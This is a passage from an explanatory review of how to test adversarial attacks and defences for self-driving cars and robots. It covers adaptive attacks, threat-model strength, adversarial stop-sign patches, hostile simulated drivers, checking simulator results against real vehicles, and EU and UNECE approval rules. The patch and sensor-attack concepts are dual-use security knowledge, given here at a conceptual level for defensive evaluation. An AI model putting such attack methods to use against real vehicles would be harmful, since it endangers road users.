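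The same problem has long affected offline tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) described resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all 13 of the published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences too.

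A good adaptive test therefore targets the weakest part of the particular defence. Wang, Xu and Li tried two such attacks on their robot defence. One was designed to leave the model's view of the arm intact, and the other to keep the detector's score low. In both cases, the attacker had to give up most of the attack's effect, until the patch did little more damage than random noise. This is better evidence than success against fixed patches, but it covers only one type of attack on one model and one set of tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that their defence is not designed to detect attacks that could mislead the robot about an object while leaving its view of the arm intact.

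In the loop, an adaptive attacker can target the defence's response as well as its detector. If every alarm stops the car, an attacker can keep it from moving just by causing false alarms. An attacker may also get several attempts, so *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends testing continuously, rather than with a fixed set of attacks, and tracking the total harm and the system's long-term usefulness.

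### How strong should the attacker be?

An attacker with complete knowledge and unlimited time may not represent the real threat. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders usually can't query intrusion detectors inside a company's network, let alone obtain their weights, so full access is highly unrealistic. Rejecting a useful defence because such an attacker can beat it could leave the system with no protection.

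Physical limits can matter as much as access. Sahu and colleagues tested their detector for camera attacks only against attackers who did not know about it. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disrupt. ROAM's threat model excludes attackers who can recover the whole order of the sensors within a single frame. That exclusion is reasonable on the hardware tested, where the control centre needed 17 to 92 milliseconds to restore the order by prediction, even though it had fewer sensors to match than an attacker would.

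These are good reasons to limit what an attacker can do, but weaker reasons to assume that the attacker knows nothing about the defence. An attacker can buy or rent the same car, read published code, or learn from failed attempts. Physical limits are harder to overcome, though a claim that an attack is too difficult also needs testing. *A No-Defense Defense* itself uses an attacker with full access, on the grounds that a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones.

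If the defence fails against the strongest attacker, the tester can add realistic limits on the attacker one at a time, such as removing access to the model's weights or allowing less computing time. A defence that fails when the attacker can calculate a new change for every frame, but holds against one patch printed in advance, may still be useful on a car whose camera feed is well protected. It would be a poor choice for a car whose software an intruder can reach.

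## How far do results from a simulator hold in the real system?

An attack that causes a crash in a simulator may fail on a real vehicle, and the reverse can also happen. Many researchers don't repeat their tests on a real machine, so they don't know whether their results hold there. In their survey of robot security, Liu and colleagues note that much of the field still relies mainly on simulation, which often idealises vision, physics, communication delays and emergency stops.

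The errors come from four sources, and any of them can make an attack look more or less harmful than it is. Simplified physics probably leads to underestimates of harm more often than overestimates.

| Source of error | Overstates the harm when | Understates the harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sensor noise | A patch keeps its designed colours in any light | The detector sees simulated objects more clearly than real ones |
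| Physics | Steering responds instantly to brief false commands | Brakes respond instantly and the road is always dry |
| Other road users | Recorded cars don't brake for a car that has strayed | Nothing follows a car that stops for no reason |
| Missing software or hardware | The missing part is a safeguard, such as a second sensor | The missing part adds delay, such as a slow onboard computer |

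### Real footage and unlit patches

In their stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues took detection rates from real video. They filmed it with a phone on sunny days while moving along the lane, with the sign at the roadside. Earlier researchers had usually moved straight towards the sign and rotated it to imitate other viewing angles, but a car does not approach a junction that way.

A side experiment in the same study suggests how misleading simulated images could have been. The researchers tested YOLOv2 entirely in simulation with two versions of the RP2 patch. With one version, it detected the patched sign in 99% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. On real footage at that distance, it detected even a clean sign in only 31% of frames. Differences between the cameras may explain part of this, because the same sign can fill more pixels in one camera than in another. But a test using the simulated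 images would have let the car detect the sign from further away than it really could, and so understated the danger.

Real footage has limits too. Wang and colleagues' rates come from footage shot on one phone in good weather, and a car's camera might do much worse in the rain, with or without a patch. Treating the misses as independent probably also understates the harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems "remains unclear".

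Wong and colleagues kept CARLA's images in their study of driving agents, but the simulator's daylight washed out the colours of their patches, which made the patches hard to optimise. They considered modelling this change, but eventually gave the patches a surface that ignores the scene's lighting. Each patch then looked much the same in sun and shade, as a glowing screen might.

This choice probably overstates the harm from the attacks that stopped the car. A patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting did not stop it, so fairly small errors in colour can make an attack fail. A printed patch on a real road would also be subject to glare, shadows and dirt. The failure of the steering attacks is more convincing, because the test favoured the attacker.

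### Generating realistic images during the run

Driving models such as UniAD and VAD were trained on real camera images, which look different from the images a conventional simulator produces. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that generates realistic images while the car drives. The simulator MetaDrive tracks the road and the vehicles, and an image generator turns their positions into camera views. The driving model plans a path from those views, and MetaDrive moves the car along it.

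The attack is a hostile driver, and each test has two runs. In the first, the other vehicles repeat a recording while the platform logs the tested car's path. A prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one of the other vehicles. The platform gives each path $\tau_i$ a score of

$$p_i\,c_i^{\,w_c}\,e^{-w_jJ(\tau_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the path's probability according to the prediction model, $c_i$ is larger the sooner the path would hit the tested car, and $J$ measures how jerky the path is. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set the importance of an early collision and a smooth ride. In the second run, the hostile vehicle follows the path with the highest score.

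Over 500 recorded stretches of driving, UniAD completed 86.7% without the hostile driver and 39.8% with it. VAD's completion rate fell from 80.6% to 40.8%.

Geng and colleagues checked the images more thoroughly than the driving. The roughly 36,000 images they generated from nuScenes scenes scored better on standard measures of realism than images from two earlier generators. When they ran UniAD on the generated images, it scored 63.1 for identifying the drivable area, close to its 69.2 on real images, but its score for detecting objects fell from 37.9 to 18.5. The researchers call the gap minimal on most measures. That fairly describes the results for road layout, but a test of avoiding other vehicles depends mainly on detecting objects.

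Comparing runs with and without the hostile driver removes some of the error caused by generated images, because both runs use them. But a model that detects objects less reliably in generated images might cope in calm traffic and still hit a car that cuts in, even if it would have detected that car in a real image. In that case, the harm measured on the platform would be too high.

Geng and colleagues argue that the hostile driver, rather than poor image quality, caused the crash in one example, because the images look almost real. Realistic images are weak evidence for this. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues warn that such images can conceal errors in physics and in cause and effect. A better check would be to give the planner the true positions of the other vehicles. If it still crashed, the images could not be the only cause.

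According to the same survey, a learned simulator's value as evidence depends partly on its independence from the system under test. The image generator and UniAD were both trained on nuScenes, and UniAD was also used to score the images, so the two may share blind spots. The driving tests instead used roads from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for which Geng and colleagues report no image scores.

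Generating the images is also slow. Each set took about 1.5 seconds, while each step of the loop represents half a second of driving, so on that hardware the simulation cannot run in real time with a physical vehicle.

### Brakes, steering and other drivers

Small simplifications in the physics can matter a lot near the last point at which a car can stop. Suppose the brakes in the stop-sign example take 0.3 seconds to respond. Like a computing delay, this shortens the distance in which the car can register the sign, from 10 metres to 6. A simulator with instant brakes would give the car about six more camera frames than it would have on the road.

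Real machinery can also weaken an attack. A steering motor takes time to turn the wheels, so it may smooth out a false command that lasts only one or two frames. A simulator that turns the wheels instantly would exaggerate the harm from such an attack. It would be more accurate for an attack that pushes steadily in one direction, because the real motor would have time to follow.

Simulated traffic can also distort the result in either direction. Recorded cars make a crash more likely because they don't react, but the hostile vehicle in Geng and colleagues' platform can make one less likely. It follows a path chosen for the tested car's earlier drive, so it may miss if the car behaves differently the second time, whereas a determined human attacker would adjust.

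### When the car remembers the sign

A test on a real product includes parts that researchers might not know to simulate. In 2025, researchers who had tested published sign attacks on sign-recognition systems in commercial cars reported that some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but did not work reliably against others. Overall, the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier work had suggested.

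The researchers believe that one major reason is spatial memory, which is common in commercial systems. Once such a system detects a sign, it stores the sign's location and keeps it even if later detections fail. In the stop-sign study, an attacker could make the tracker drop a sign by hiding it for enough consecutive frames. Against a system with spatial memory, the attacker has to prevent the first detection.

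Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, the misses are independent, and a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. The chance that the attack hides the sign for all 15 frames of an approach is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign. If the detector recognises the fake in only 10% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 15 frames is $1-0.9^{15}$, or about 79%.

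A simulator without this memory therefore overstates the harm from hiding signs and understates the harm from fake ones. Real misses tend to cluster, which would make hiding easier and faking harder than in this calculation. A system may also need several detections before it stores a sign. The researchers designed new measures of attack success that account for the memory. When they applied these measures to earlier attacks, some results contradicted claims in the original papers.

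These findings also limit what the stop-sign study shows about cars on sale. Its redesigned patches beat every tracker setting that Wang and colleagues tried, but none of those trackers remembered a sign by its location. The patches might still work on a car with spatial memory if they hid the sign from the moment it first came into range.

### Connecting the simulator to a vehicle

MetAdv (Liu et al., 2025) links CARLA to physical vehicles so that testers can move from simulated runs to real ones. It includes 23 attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that put a pattern on an object. One renderer optimises the pattern, while CARLA supplies the background. The platform can also record brain activity and eye movements in tests with a human driver.

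The three-page paper shows how these parts fit together, but it reports no attack run both in simulation and on a vehicle. It therefore provides no evidence about how well the platform's simulated results transfer. Geng and colleagues validated their simulator's images but never connected the simulator to a vehicle.

### Repeating the attack on hardware

To validate a simulator for this purpose, a tester repeats some of the benign and attacked runs on the real system. The tester then compares the simulated and real results, looking at the drop in success caused by the attack as well as the raw scores. The example below compares two simulators with 50 pairs of runs on a real vehicle.

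| | Success without the attack | Success under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| Simulator B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Real vehicle | 80% | 44% | 36 points |

Simulator B matches the vehicle perfectly in ordinary driving but fails to reproduce most of the attack's effect. A tester who compared only runs without an attack would choose it over simulator A, which overestimates how well the vehicle drives normally but reproduces the attack's effect accurately.

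Fifty pairs are enough to detect a large error like simulator B's, but too few to establish that simulator A is accurate. If 20 of the real pairs went from success to failure and two went the other way, the 95% interval for the drop in success rate is about 36 ± 15 percentage points. Narrowing it to ± 5 points would take around 475 pairs, which few laboratories could afford to run on a real car.

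Simulator A might also be right by accident, if its images make the attack too weak, its traffic makes the consequences too severe, and the two errors cancel out. The tester can look for such errors by checking one part of the simulator at a time. To check the images, the tester can compare the detector's outputs on real and simulated images from the same positions. To check the physics, the tester can send the real vehicle's recorded commands to the simulated vehicle, which should follow the same path. The simulation also has to use the latency of the computer in the vehicle.

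Repeating a random sample of both successful and failed simulated attacks on the real vehicle would test whether the simulator overstates or understates the harm. Many researchers would naturally repeat only their most successful attacks, which can show that the simulator overstates the harm but can't reveal attacks that failed in simulation and would work on the road.

The sample should include attacks that an algorithm optimised in the simulator. In their world-model survey, Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. An attacker's search can similarly find a pattern that works only because of a flaw in how the simulator draws it. Checking the simulator with random noise would probably miss that flaw.

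Liu and colleagues' survey of robot security recommends testing at three levels:

- Level 1 uses standard simulators for large tests that others can repeat.
- Level 2 checks whether the results survive realistic sensing, for example by printing a patch and filming it.
- Level 3 tests attacks and defences on a real robot in closed loop.

The stop-sign study covers level 2 for its detectors, but it tested the car only in simulation. Ye and colleagues' tests with printed patches and a robot arm reached level 3, with only 15 trials per patch. The protocol does not specify how closely results at different levels must agree, so a tester should set the acceptable difference before starting.

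For dangerous tests at level 3, the survey recommends safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. But low speed can make an attack look less harmful, because a slower car has more frames to detect a sign and, at half the speed, needs a quarter of the distance to brake. The tester can run the simulator at the same low speed, check that its results match the real test, and then use it for higher speeds, which is reasonable only if nothing important changes as the car goes faster.

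The survey also recommends measuring attack success separately for the robot's plan and for the final outcome, which helps to explain why results differ between simulation and the robot. If an attack changes the plan equally often in both, but causes less harm on the robot, the simulator's images are probably adequate. The error is more likely to be in the physics, the controller or a safeguard that the simulator lacks.

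### What regulators require

Regulators already accept simulation as part of the evidence that a driverless vehicle is safe, provided the manufacturer can show the simulation is credible. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. One of its stated aims is to give authorities criteria for judging a manufacturer's results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", meaning simulators and the software around them. Part 4 of its third annex sets out the principles for assessing credibility and the documents manufacturers must provide.

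*Digital Twin Qualification*, by the engineering company Validas, states that manufacturers have to show that their models accurately represent real conditions, and that the required steps include checking the code and calculations. Siemens describes a similar framework from UN guidelines, which compares simulated results with real-world performance and examines how the manufacturer manages its models. UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, has comparable principles for driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible for the car.

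In June 2026, a UNECE forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It also requires credible testing methods, such as simulation, track tests and road trials (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*).

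Authorities may also run their own simulations to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), such tests should stay within the "scope and capability" of the simulator. This limit matters for attacks because a simulator that accurately reproduces one car cutting in front of another may still draw a printed patch in the wrong colours.

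The EU regulation's main safety definitions do not mention attackers. The regulation defines operational safety in terms of hazards such as missed detections, fog, sunlight, and foreseeable misuse or mistakes by people. Its "critical scenarios" include rare conditions, human factors and communication problems. A patch on a stop sign could cause a missed detection, but these definitions do not require manufacturers to test patches designed for that purpose.

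To get a vehicle approved, manufacturers must describe how it prevents simple unauthorised activation or interference. *EU ADS Type Approval*, a guide by kvynlim, lists cybersecurity and software updates among the subjects that an approval file should cover. UN Regulation No. 155 separately requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats to their vehicles and test their countermeasures, but it doesn't prescribe a closed-loop test with and without an attack.
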